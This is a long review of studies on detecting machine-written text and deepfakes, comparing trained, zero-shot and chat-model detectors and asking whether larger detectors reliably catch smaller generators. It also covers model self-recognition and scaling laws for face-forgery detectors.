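Solaiman and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their detector passed 90% accuracy at around 100 tokens, or about 70 English words. Training the detector on excerpts of random length raised its accuracy on short texts without requiring a larger model.

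### Detectors that trained on a different generator

Most of the high scores so far come from detectors trained on text from the same generator they were tested on. Pagnoni and colleagues also simulated an adversary who trains a new generator. They trained RoBERTa-large on text from the 1.5B GPT-2 and tested it on text from GPT-3, where its accuracy was 64.8%.

The paper also reports F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of machine texts caught. Accuracy and F1 together imply that RoBERTa-large caught about 35% of GPT-3's texts, compared with 97% of GPT-2's, and wrongly flagged about 5% of human texts in both tests. Nearly all the lost accuracy therefore came from missed machine text. The larger detector hardly helped on GPT-3, where RoBERTa-base scored 63.6%, only 1.3 points below RoBERTa-large. On GPT-2, the known generator, the gap was 7.2 points.

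Their full results include a case where the larger detector did worse. The next table shows accuracy on nucleus-sampled text from the 1.5B GPT-2, broken down by which GPT-2 model supplied the training examples.

| Detector | Trained on 1.5B | Trained on 774M | Trained on 355M | Trained on 124M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (110M) | 74.9% | 75.5% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| BERT-large (340M) | 79.3% | 84.7% | 82.2% | 65.6% |
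| RoBERTa-base (125M) | 88.7% | 88.8% | 84.5% | 63.1% |
| RoBERTa-large (356M) | 95.9% | 95.4% | 86.9% | 62.7% |

The larger version of each detector scored higher when the training examples came from the 1.5B or 774M model. When they came from the 124M model, BERT-base outscored BERT-large by almost 11 points, and RoBERTa-large no longer outscored RoBERTa-base. A plausible explanation is that the larger detectors had more closely fitted peculiarities of the small generator that the larger generator did not share.

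Pagnoni and colleagues describe a related failure that they call shortcut learning. One of their detectors was trained on human news articles that had an extra space before each punctuation mark. It scored 99.9% on similar data and 60% on data without the extra spaces.

A detector's performance also depends on the size of the generator used to train it. In OpenAI's tests with nucleus sampling, RoBERTa-large trained on output from the 124M GPT-2 scored 99.3% on that model's text but 79.3% on text from the 1.5B GPT-2. After training on the 1.5B model's output, it scored 96.0% on that model's text and 96.9% on the 124M model's. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that training on a large generator prepares a detector for smaller ones, as did Pagnoni and colleagues.

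GPT-3 was an exception. After training on GPT-3's output, RoBERTa-large scored 92.8% on it, but only 52.6% on the 1.5B GPT-2 and 62.9% on the 124M GPT-2, again with nucleus sampling. The detector had nearly three times as many parameters as the 124M generator and still did little better than guessing. Pagnoni and colleagues could not say whether the cause was minor differences in style or a more basic difference between the two generators.

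Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2024), in *From Text to Source*, tested transfer on a much wider set of generators. They trained a separate copy of one detector, DeBERTaV3-base, on text from each of 43 language models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, then tested every copy on every generator. Larger generators were harder to detect, especially for detectors trained on small ones. A detector trained on the 124M GPT-2 had an AUC of 0.98 on that model and 0.87 on LLaMA-65B. One trained on LLaMA-65B had an AUC of 0.94 on LLaMA-65B and 0.92 on the 124M GPT-2, so it was worse at detecting the small model than the detector trained on that model.

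These losses are small compared with the collapse from GPT-3 to GPT-2, and the generation settings may be one reason. Antoun and colleagues had every model generate text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and selects the most probable, and limited the choice to ten tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that beam search was the easiest of their sampling strategies to detect, with an average AUC of 0.997. If beam search left the same trace in the text of all 43 generators, that trace would help any detector trained on one generator work on the others.

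*Supervised Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, 2023) compared generators from two families, BLOOM and GPT. Detectors trained on text from one size of generator worked well on text from most other sizes, but those trained on a 175B generator worked poorly on 1B ones. Detectors also transferred poorly between families, particularly from BLOOM to GPT. How generators were built can therefore affect transfer more than their size does.

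In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report results that seem at first to conflict with the advice to train on the largest generator. They trained detectors on the output of each of 13 generators, starting from ELECTRA-large, a model that had learned to spot words replaced by another model. On news articles, the detector trained on the 774M GPT-2 was 4.4 points more accurate on the 1.5B GPT-2 than the detector trained on the 1.5B model itself. The detector trained on the 1.5B model lost 4.9 points on the 774M model. They conjecture that the smaller generator makes similar mistakes to the larger one, but a wider range of them.

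Most of the pairs that Pagnoni and colleagues tested differed in size by a factor of about two, while the sharp drops in detection performance in OpenAI's experiment occurred between models that differed by a factor of twelve. Pagnoni and colleagues also found almost no drop between the 774M and 1.5B models. The two sets of findings are compatible if detectors transfer well between neighbouring model sizes and less well as the gap grows.

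Pu and colleagues also trained a single detector on text from all 13 generators. On news articles, its accuracy against GPT-4 was 88.2%. A version trained without GPT-4 and three other large models, but with GPT-3, still scored 85.9%. When they left out both GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI's recent models, accuracy on GPT-4 fell to 42.7%. Because half of the test articles were human, a score below 50% means that the detector flagged human articles more often than GPT-4's.

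### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments use much larger detectors. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) collected text from 21 language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Phi and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. They turned 16 of the open models, with 3 billion to 14.7 billion parameters, into detectors that label each token as human- or machine-written. They trained every detector on a mixture of text from all 21 models.

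All 16 detectors labelled between 99.3% and 99.6% of tokens correctly. The best was Phi-4, which was among the largest at 14.7 billion parameters. But the Qwen2.5 detectors with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all scored 99.3%. With accuracy so close to 100%, any effect of size would be hard to detect. The researchers also caution that the near-perfect scores may be partly due to the controlled data.

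Accuracy had more room to improve on a harder task, in which the detectors had to separate GPT-4.1 nano's text from everything else, including text by the other 20 models. Accuracy rose from 92.2% to 92.9% and 93.5% across the three Qwen2.5 sizes, and from 92.3% for Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, to 94.7% for Phi-4. In the Falcon3 family, however, the 7B model scored slightly lower than the 3B one. When the detectors instead had to recognise text from their own model family, the largest model in each family did best, but again by a modest margin. These gains are far smaller than those in the Grover experiment. One reason may be that Gromadzki and colleagues trained only the final layer of each detector.

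They also tested an existing open detector with 430 million parameters, which scored 88.0%. The gap between this and Phi-4's 99.6% may not be due to size, because the smaller detector had not been trained on this data, could process only the first 768 tokens of a text, and was scored on whole texts rather than tokens.

The largest system in the study performed worst. It combined 21 detectors, with 416 billion parameters in total, each trained to recognise one generator, and flagged a text if any of them did. It caught 98.8% of machine texts but also flagged about 61% of human texts, so its overall accuracy was only 71.3%. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, a false positive rate of 4.4% each would be enough to produce the 61%. Pu and colleagues had also found that pooling the training data worked better than combining separate detectors. On news, one detector trained on the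 mixture averaged 88.0%, compared with 81.1% for a vote among specialised detectors.

*LLMTrace* (2025) provides a comparison in which the smallest generators were the hardest to catch. Its detectors had to locate the machine-written passages in texts of mixed authorship. One used Mistral, a large language model, and the other used mmBERT, a much smaller multilingual encoder. F1 scores for the passages were as follows:

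| Generator size | Texts | Mistral detector | mmBERT detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8B | 32 | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| 8B to 30B | 32 | 0.903 | 0.746 |
| Over 30B, open | 113 | 0.859 | 0.695 |
| Proprietary frontier models | 4,539 | 0.828 | 0.855 |

Most generators in the smallest group were rare in the detectors' training data, which probably explains the low scores. The group has only 32 texts, so the exact figures mean little. The last row uses a large sample, and the smaller detector did slightly better on it.

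Several other studies held the detectors fixed and compared generators. *DACTYL* (2025) measured partial AUC, which counts only thresholds at which a detector catches at least half of the machine text and wrongly flags at most 5% of human text. In five model families, the larger model was harder to detect. For example, GPT-4o was harder to detect than GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder than Claude Haiku. Five of the nine classifiers scored zero on Gemini 1.5 Pro, meaning those five could not catch half of its texts without wrongly flagging more than 5% of human texts. However, DeepSeek-V3 was easy to detect despite its 671 billion parameters.

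*When Detection Fails* (2025) tested detectors on social media posts from generators fine-tuned on real tweets. At a 1% false positive rate, the strongest detector caught 43% of the posts from each of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but only 16% of GPT-4o mini's and 12% of GPT-4o's. Posts were completely detectable when the generators had neither fine-tuning nor an example tweet to imitate, so adapting them to real tweets had more effect than any difference in size.

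How often detectors flag human writing also depends on which model has edited it. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), detectors flagged 45% of human texts that Llama-2 had polished in extremely minor ways, and between 25% and 32% of those polished by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3 models. Llama-2 is also the oldest of these models, so either size or age could explain the difference.

Larger generators are therefore still harder to catch in many comparisons within a family, as older work found, but not consistently. Garcés Arias and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generator size in three of the four families they examined. The recent studies provide weaker evidence than the Grover experiment that larger detectors perform better. The gains are a few points at most when the detector has trained on the generator's output, and none of the recent studies tests every combination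 of generator and detector size. Their generators also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

### Opponents who react

In nearly all of these experiments, the generator does not adapt to the detector, though a few include a limited response. Zellers and colleagues gave the generator whichever of six sampling settings was hardest for each detector. Pagnoni and colleagues fine-tuned known generators on COVID-19 news, while their detectors had trained only on general web text from the 1.5B GPT-2. On the fine-tuned generators, RoBERTa-large averaged 81.5% and ELECTRA-large 86.3%, a difference the researchers attribute to ELECTRA's training in spotting replaced words. RoBERTa-large averaged 98.0% when trained on the fine-tuned generators' output.

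Antoun and colleagues also tested their detectors on adversarial texts in an academic or encyclopedic style. The detectors' average AUC was only 0.67, although the unfamiliar subject matter may account for part of the drop.

In each case, the researchers chose the change in advance. They did not rewrite texts after seeing the detector's scores or train a generator to lower those scores. Someone who can run the detector can do both, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this risk when they released their detector's code.

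## Experiments with detectors that use no training examples

Trained detectors often fail on generators whose output was missing from their training data. Zero-shot detectors have no training examples to overfit. In a 2023 experiment with one popular zero-shot test, detection got worse when the test used a larger language model. Zellers and colleagues had found the opposite trend with Grover.

### The curvature test

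Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced the curvature test in 2023 as part of a detector called DetectGPT. The operator first uses a language model to compute log *p*(*x*), the logarithm of the probability it gives to a passage *x*. A second model then makes *k* slightly altered copies, blanking out short stretches that add up to about 15% of the passage and filling them with new words. The language model scores each copy *x̃ᵢ*, and the operator subtracts the average of these scores from the score of the original:

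*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − (1/*k*) Σ log *p*(*x̃ᵢ*)

Suppose a passage scores −240 and four altered copies score −252, −249, −255 and −248. The copies average −251, so *d* is 11. Another passage scores −300 and its copies score −303, −297, −304 and −300, which gives a *d* of only 1. With a threshold of 5, the operator would flag only the first passage.

The test works because a generator picks words to which it assigns high probability, so almost any change makes its text less probable. People choose words for other reasons, so replacing a few of them may raise or lower the probability. Comparing a passage with its own altered copies also corrects for the subject, because a passage about an obscure topic has a low probability, but so do its copies.

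Mitchell and colleagues designed the test for a known generator, and it computes scores from that generator's own probabilities. When the generator is unknown, or its owner does not publish its probabilities, the operator has to score the text with a different model.

### Smaller scoring models did better

*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) tested which substitute works best by using 23 language models, with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, to detect text from 15 generators. Each test used 300 human passages from encyclopedia articles or amateur stories, and 300 machine passages that the generator wrote by continuing the first 20 tokens of each human passage.

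At detecting ChatGPT's text, OPT-125M, a small open model from Facebook, had an AUC of 0.81. OPT-6.7B, from the same family but with 54 times as many parameters, scored 0.58. GPT-J-6B scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

The conference version, *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2024), gives different figures for the same three detectors on ChatGPT's text: 0.86, 0.67 and 0.62. It also adds GPT-4 as a generator, on which they scored 0.90, 0.71 and 0.65. The ranking is the same in both versions, but the large models' failure on ChatGPT is less severe in the later one. Part of its grid of AUCs:

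| Generator | OPT-125M detector | OPT-350M detector | OPT-1.3B detector | OPT-6.7B detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| OPT-350M | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The large detector did worst on text from the smallest generators, where it should have done best if larger detectors reliably caught the output of smaller models. Averaged over all the generators, the AUC was 0.92 with OPT-125M as the detector, 0.54 with OPT-6.7B and 0.47 with GPT-J-6B.

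A detector with an AUC of 0.33 still provides some information. On text from DistilGPT2, the smallest GPT-2 variant in the experiment, OPT-6.7B had an AUC of 0.15, so it gave the human passage the higher score in about 85% of pairs. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would have raised the AUC to 0.85. But an operator would need to know that the generator was small, since the reversed rule would have an AUC of only 0.29 on text from GPT-4.

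More training had an effect similar to larger size. The researchers also ran the test with partly trained versions of Pythia, a model family released with copies from many points in training. The AUC of the 2.8B Pythia on ChatGPT's text fell from 0.75 after 1,000 training steps to 0.60 after 50,000 and 0.52 after all 143,000. The 70M version changed little, peaking at 0.79 and ending at 0.75. The test became less useful as a model fitted its training data more closely, and since the number of parameters stays the same during training, it cannot alone explain why larger models did worse.

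### Why the large models failed

Mireshghallah and colleagues examined the likelihoods behind these scores and found that a model gives high likelihood to text from models of its own size or larger, and lower likelihood to text from smaller ones. OPT-125M predicts human writing poorly, so text from almost any generator scores higher than human text does. OPT-6.7B predicts human writing much better, which raises the scores of human passages, while the flaws in a small generator's text lower the scores of machine passages. The two sets of scores then overlap, or human passages score higher than machine passages.

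The log-ratio test counts a high probability under the larger model as evidence of human writing, whereas the curvature test counts a high score as evidence of machine writing. The large model predicts human writing better, which therefore makes the curvature test less accurate.

The experiment is evidence against using a large model's likelihoods alone to detect machine-written text when the generator is unknown. It provides little evidence about large trained detectors, which can learn from labelled examples whether a high likelihood suggests a machine or a human author, or about tests that compare two models.

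Even among tests that use one model, the result depends on the test and the generator. The conference version also tested plain log-likelihood, which uses no altered copies. On ChatGPT and GPT-4 text, OPT-125M and OPT-6.7B both had an AUC of 0.94, higher than either had with the curvature test. But the larger model still did worse on text from small generators. On OPT-125M's output, OPT-6.7B had an AUC of 0.40, compared with 0.99 for OPT-125M.

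The curvature test also works better when the model that writes the altered copies is larger. With a 60-million-parameter model in place of the 3-billion-parameter one, the copies were so clumsy that every original looked probable by comparison, which made human and machine passages harder to tell apart.

### Comparing a text with what the model expected

Making and scoring dozens of copies is slow. Fast-DetectGPT, which Guangsheng Bao and colleagues introduced later in 2023, needs no copies. At each position, a language model already lists the probability of every possible next token, so the operator can calculate what score a text would get on average if the model had redrawn every token. The detector subtracts this expected score μ from the actual one and divides by the standard deviation σ:

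*d*(*x*) = (log *p*(*x*) − μ) / σ

Suppose that at each of 100 positions the model gives the most likely token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. If the text uses the most likely token at 50 positions, it has the expected score and *d* is 0. If it does so at 60 positions, *d* is 2, which is evidence that a machine wrote the text.

Binoculars, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues published in 2024, uses two closely related models and takes a ratio:

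*B*(*x*) = log PPL(*x*) / log X-PPL(*x*)

The numerator is the logarithm of the text's perplexity under one model. The denominator is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other model. A low ratio is evidence of machine writing. The two models are usually Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. *PADBen* (2025) lists 0.9015 as the standard threshold.

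The denominator, cross-perplexity, corrects for unusual subjects. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) describes what the developers call the "Capybara Problem", in which a generator given a strange prompt produces text with high perplexity, which a detector using perplexity alone misclassifies as human writing. Suppose a human news report has a log-perplexity of 3.1 and a generated story about a capybara has 3.4. Perplexity alone would rank the story as more human than the report. But if their cross-perplexities are 3.0 and 4.1, the ratios are 1.03 and 0.83, and Binoculars flags only the story as machine-generated.

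The accuracy of these detectors still depends heavily on how the generator samples. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), Fast-DetectGPT's AUC ranged from 0.95 to 0.17 across one series of sampling settings. Binoculars also misses much of the text from newer models when the false positive rate must be very low.

### Later results on the size of the scoring model

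In *Glimpse*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to show that large models can be good general-purpose detectors after all. Companies do not release their largest models, and OpenAI's interface gave the probability of each token in a text but the probabilities of only a few alternatives at each position. Fast-DetectGPT needs the probabilities of all the alternatives. Glimpse estimates the missing ones by assuming that probabilities fall in a regular way from the most likely token to the least. The researchers then ran Fast-DetectGPT with different scoring models on news, stories and medical answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

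| Scoring model | Parameters | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.746 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 0.787 |
| GPT-Neo, paired with GPT-J | 2.7B and 6B | 0.906 |
| OpenAI Babbage | 1.3B | 0.919 |
| OpenAI Davinci | 175B | 0.937 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175B | 0.954 |
| GPT-4 | Not disclosed | 0.955 |

Larger OpenAI models did better, but the gain was small for the increase in size. Davinci has about 135 times as many parameters as Babbage, and its AUC was 0.018 higher. Model family made a much bigger difference, since Babbage has a sixth of Llama-3-8B's parameters and its AUC was 0.13 higher. The benefit of size also varied with the generator. On ChatGPT's text, Babbage, Davinci and GPT-3.5 all had an AUC of about 0.976, while on Gemini's they scored 0.81, 0.86 and 0.92.

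Bao and colleagues found that Babbage caught more generated texts than the larger models at false positive rates below 0.1%. But the test used only 450 human texts, so a rate that low allows no false positives, and the comparison depends on each model's single highest-scoring human text.

More recent results on size are also mixed. *Variation is the Key* (2026) tested a detector that compares a text with rewritten versions of it, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters as scorers. Larger scorers clearly did better on text from recent generators but made little difference on older benchmarks. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026), a detector scored 83.7% with Gemma-2B models and 77.1% with the newer Gemma-2-2B models, which are about the same size.

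Matching the scoring model to the generator can improve detection more than using a larger scoring model. *kNNProxy* (2026) adjusts a scoring model's predictions using a stored collection of text from the generator. With a pair of 7B Falcon models adjusted this way, Binoculars reached an average AUC of 0.990. On the same generators without adjustment, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.596 and DetectGPT 0.344. The detection methods also differ, so the adjustment may not account for all of the improvement. The adjustment also requires text from the generator, which removes much of the advantage of a zero-shot detector.

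### Which way the perplexity signal points

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, March 2026) is a benchmark that compares many kinds of detector on two sets of answers to questions. ChatGPT wrote the machine answers in one set, and Mistral-7B, an open model, wrote those in the other. The researchers matched the lengths of human and machine answers so that detectors could not succeed just by flagging long ones.

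The researchers report an "inversion" of the perplexity signal. A detector that flagged high perplexity as machine-made did worse than guessing, because the machine answers were far more predictable than the human ones. Under the smallest GPT-2, median perplexity was 44 for human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's in the first set, and 40 for human answers and 18 for Mistral's in the second. When they flagged low perplexity instead, AUCs rose to between 0.89 and 0.93.

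Most zero-shot detectors, including the curvature test, already assumed that machine text is more probable than human text, so the inversion is surprising only to someone who expects machine text to be less predictable. That older expectation had some basis, since Grover's articles had higher perplexity than human ones when it sampled freely. Whether machine text is more or less probable depends on how the generator samples, how its developers trained it, and how it compares with the scoring model. An operator who knows none of these may misread which scores indicate machine text, and a larger scoring model does not remove that risk. The benchmark's two generators also date from 2022 and 2023, so results on them are weak evidence about current models.

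Scoring-model size had almost no effect in the benchmark. On ChatGPT's answers, the 117M GPT-2 had an AUC of 0.910 and the 1.5B version 0.892. On Mistral's answers, the larger model did better, with 0.931 compared to 0.907 for the smaller one.

Baidya and colleagues also tried the difference between a large and a small model's log-probabilities as a detection score, which is the log-ratio test applied without knowing the generator. Its AUC was 0.50 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.69 on Mistral's. That test's mathematical guarantee holds only when the small model is the generator, which was not the case here.

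### Asking a chat model

The most direct form of the claim that larger detectors work better is that a large enough chat model can tell whether a machine wrote a text by reading it. In 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and critics mocked the magazine for doing so. The writer was later cleared of misconduct.

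The March 2026 benchmark supports the critics. The researchers asked seven chat models for a judgement without giving them any labelled examples, and measured these AUCs:

| Chat model | ChatGPT's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 | 0.73 |
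| GPT-4o-mini | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The smallest models performed close to chance, and larger ones generally did better, though Qwen2.5-14B did worse than the older Llama-2-13B. The best result only matched the 117M GPT-2, whose perplexity scores had an AUC of 0.91 on both sets. RoBERTa-base, a trained detector with 125 million parameters, scored above 0.999 when trained on the same kind of answers.

The prompt also affected the scores. Llama-2-13B tended to answer "no" whatever the text, and its AUC was between 0.36 and 0.71 until the researchers reworded the question and corrected for this bias. Adding labelled examples to the prompt lowered the AUC of every model with at least 7 billion parameters. Asking Llama-2-13B to reason before answering raised its AUC to as much as 0.90, but that test used only 30 texts.

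Models released later in 2026 do much better. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt to ask 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 who wrote the prose of 860 documents, including human drafts that an AI had polished. Accuracy was 55% for GPT-4o from 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2 from 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026. Across the 61 models with a score on a standard index of general capability, that score had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy at judging both prose and ideas.

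The best models now match trained detectors. On a larger collection of about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial detector. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. The documents averaged 751 words, which makes them easier to judge than short posts.

This is the best recent evidence that a more capable model can catch a less capable one's output, but it concerns capability more than size. The companies do not disclose their largest models' parameter counts. Qwen3.8 27B, an open model from August 2026 with 27 billion parameters, reached 78%, far above GPT-4o two years earlier, so better training can produce large gains in a fairly small model. Newer models were probably also trained on more machine-written text and more discussion of its typical features.

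Many of the benchmarks were public, so the models might have seen some of the test documents in training. Desai and colleagues therefore tested detectors on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles that appeared after all the models were released, detectors flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those Pangram had labelled human. Some of these flags may be correct, because nobody verified who wrote the articles and Pangram may have missed text from newer generators.

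Text that combines human and AI work remains harder to classify. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly labelled all the fully human documents and 96.5% of the fully machine-written ones, but only 81% of those in which an AI system had written or polished a person's ideas. Some of these edits were so small that "human" would be a reasonable label. Capable models can also be misled by a wrong clue. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in the text from before chatbots existed as proof that a human wrote it. Its accuracy on AI prose based on human ideas fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument.

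*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) tested earlier models on documents that AI systems had edited in stages. At an intermediate stage, GPT-5.4's F1 score for AI text was 34% on essays and between 0.5% and 8% on reports, news and abstracts. Claude Haiku instead mistook many human-written abstracts for AI text, and its accuracy on abstracts was only 53% before any AI editing.

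### Whether models recognise their own writing

A model that could recognise its own style would have an advantage over a larger outside detector. An operator with access to a model's probabilities can often use that model to detect its own output. In the curvature experiment, even GPT-J-6B had an AUC of 0.88 on its own text. Asking a chat model whether it wrote something is a different test, because the model answers in words and cannot directly look up the probabilities it gave to the text.

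Earlier studies conflict on whether language models can recognise their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three of them. Panickssery and colleagues found some ability, which extra training greatly improved. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability, because models chose the answer they rated best, whoever had written it. Laine and colleagues found that only some models did clearly better than chance. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-3-8B could recognise its own text on several tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly.

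In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models fell below a baseline of 90% accuracy and rarely labeled a text as their own. The March 2026 benchmark reports an AUC of 0.36 to 0.54 for Mistral-7B on the set containing its own answers, and concludes that a model cannot reliably detect its own output. One model is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since Llama-2-13B scored in a similar range before the researchers corrected its prompt, and they list no such correction for Mistral.

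Frontier models are now much better at recognising the style of a company's models than at identifying the particular model. Desai and colleagues asked five models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 generators. For text from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 97.8% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%. But Opus 5.5 never named the exact model for text from the 24 generators released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company, probably because its training data contained more text from older models.

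Recognition was also much worse for other companies' models. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 35% of their texts, and the three best detectors attributed nearly all of the text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, so Kimi K3 may have learned Claude's style from it. Such mistakes do not necessarily hurt origin detection, since a detector that mistakes Kimi's text for Claude's can still correctly classify it as machine-written. Desai and colleagues likewise found that models' recognition of their own writing had minimal effect on how they scored machine-written stories.

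## Scaling experiments on deepfake detectors

Deepfakes are generated or altered images, videos and recordings that pass for genuine. Most deepfake detectors are trained, and several experiments since 2025 have measured how their accuracy changes with the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For one of the largest, *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) built ScaleDF, a collection of 5.8 million real face images from 51 existing datasets and 8.8 million fakes from 102 generation methods. The methods swap one face for another, transfer an expression, edit a feature such as hair or age, make a face talk, or generate an entirely new face. They range from a 2015 script that warps one photograph onto another to OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.

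### Variety in the training data

The researchers trained on 46 of the real sources and 88 of the methods. They tested on the rest and on six public benchmarks from 2019 to 2024, for seven test sets in all. Their detector was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. In most experiments it had 86 million parameters. It had learned to classify ordinary photographs before they trained it to label faces as real or fake.

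They first varied the number of generation methods while keeping all the real images, then varied the number of real sources while keeping all the fakes. For each number they drew ten random selections and trained a detector on each. The average error followed a power law,

1 − AUC = *A* · *N*^(−α),

where *N* is the number of methods or sources. For methods, *A* was 0.618 and α was 0.375. For real sources, *A* was 0.729 and α was 0.476. With all 88 training methods the law gives an AUC of 0.885, and the measured value was 0.886.

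Halving the error requires multiplying *N* by 2^(1/α), which is about 6.3 for methods and 4.3 for real sources. With these constants, an average AUC of 0.95 would take about 820 methods or 280 real sources (Wang and colleagues give rounder figures of 700 and 300). Both are long extrapolations, and the researchers reached only 102 methods after trying to include as many as possible. They also caution that other architectures or data would probably give different constants.

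The law also describes averages, and results varied a lot depending on which sources were selected. Detectors trained with 16 real sources had mean AUCs from 0.68 to 0.86, while the worst selection of 32 sources scored 0.81.

More images from the same sources and methods helped much less. Discarding nine tenths of the real images, but keeping all 46 sources, lowered the AUC only from 0.886 to 0.879. Discarding nine tenths of the fakes lowered it to 0.876. When the researchers varied the number of real and fake images together, the gains flattened out beyond about ten million. Their fitted curve levels off at an AUC of 0.888, so even unlimited images from the same sources and methods would add almost nothing. The smallest runs may have scored lower partly because they trained too briefly. If every run made the same 20 passes through its data, the smallest, with about 14,000 images, updated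 the network only about 140 times.

Variety in the training data helps most when it includes examples similar to the test items. Wang and colleagues removed FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset that had supplied one real source and four deepfake methods, and retrained on the rest of the data, which still covered 84 methods. The AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.758 on DeepFakeDetection (2019) and from 0.915 to 0.868 on Celeb-DF V2 (2020). It changed by at most 0.004 on the three newest test sets.

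### Detector size in ScaleDF

The researchers then trained five sizes of detector on the full collection. The table includes the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real items it wrongly flags.

| Detector parameters | Mean AUC, seven test sets | Mean EER | AUC on DeepFakeDetection (2019) | AUC on ScaleDF's own test set |
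|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22M | 0.856 | 21.7% | 0.785 | 0.948 |
| 38M | 0.864 | 20.9% | 0.764 | 0.953 |
| 86M | 0.886 | 18.4% | 0.793 | 0.968 |
| 303M | 0.900 | 16.3% | 0.803 | 0.976 |
| 631M | 0.899 | 15.7% | 0.795 | 0.982 |

Mean AUC rose with detector size up to about 300 million parameters, then levelled off. Wang and colleagues think this limit comes from the data rather than the task, and that larger detectors would keep improving with a more varied collection. Testing this directly would require training detectors of each size on several amounts of data, which they did not do.

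The results on individual test sets fit their explanation fairly well, though. When the detector grew from 303 million to 631 million parameters, the AUC fell on the three benchmarks from 2019 and 2020 and rose or stayed the same on the four newer test sets. On ScaleDF's own test set, the EER dropped from 7.2% to 4.7%. So the largest detector was better on forgeries like those it had trained on, and worse by about as much on older ones. Some of these differences are around 0.01 and could be due to chance, since there is only one result per size.

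Increasing detector size from 22 million to 303 million parameters, a factor of 14, cut the average error (1 − AUC) by about 31%. The fitted law predicts the same reduction from 2.6 times as many generation methods. Randomly compressing and distorting the training images also had a larger effect than size, raising the AUC of the 86-million-parameter detector from 0.818 to 0.886.

ScaleDF casts some doubt on the belief that a large detector reliably catches small generators. The 631M-parameter detector had its worst result on DeepFakeDetection, whose 2019 face-swapping models were almost certainly far smaller than GPT-Image-1, one of the methods in the ScaleDF test set. The benchmarks also differ in filming, compression and cropping, so generator size is unlikely to be the main reason for that result, but the older, simpler generators were still not easy for the large detector to catch.

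### Larger general-purpose vision models

The ceiling at 300 million parameters does not hold for every kind of detector. In *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) used two families of vision models trained on unlabeled photographs. They left each model's weights unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using 1,000 real images and 1,000 fakes from a single generator. They then tested the classifier on images from ten commercial generators not used in training.

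| Model size | DINOv2 accuracy | DINOv3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.4% | 64.6% |
| Base | 57.1% | 70.3% |
| Large | 61.2% | 76.7% |
| Huge | 61.4% | 77.8% |
| 7B | no such model | 87.5% |

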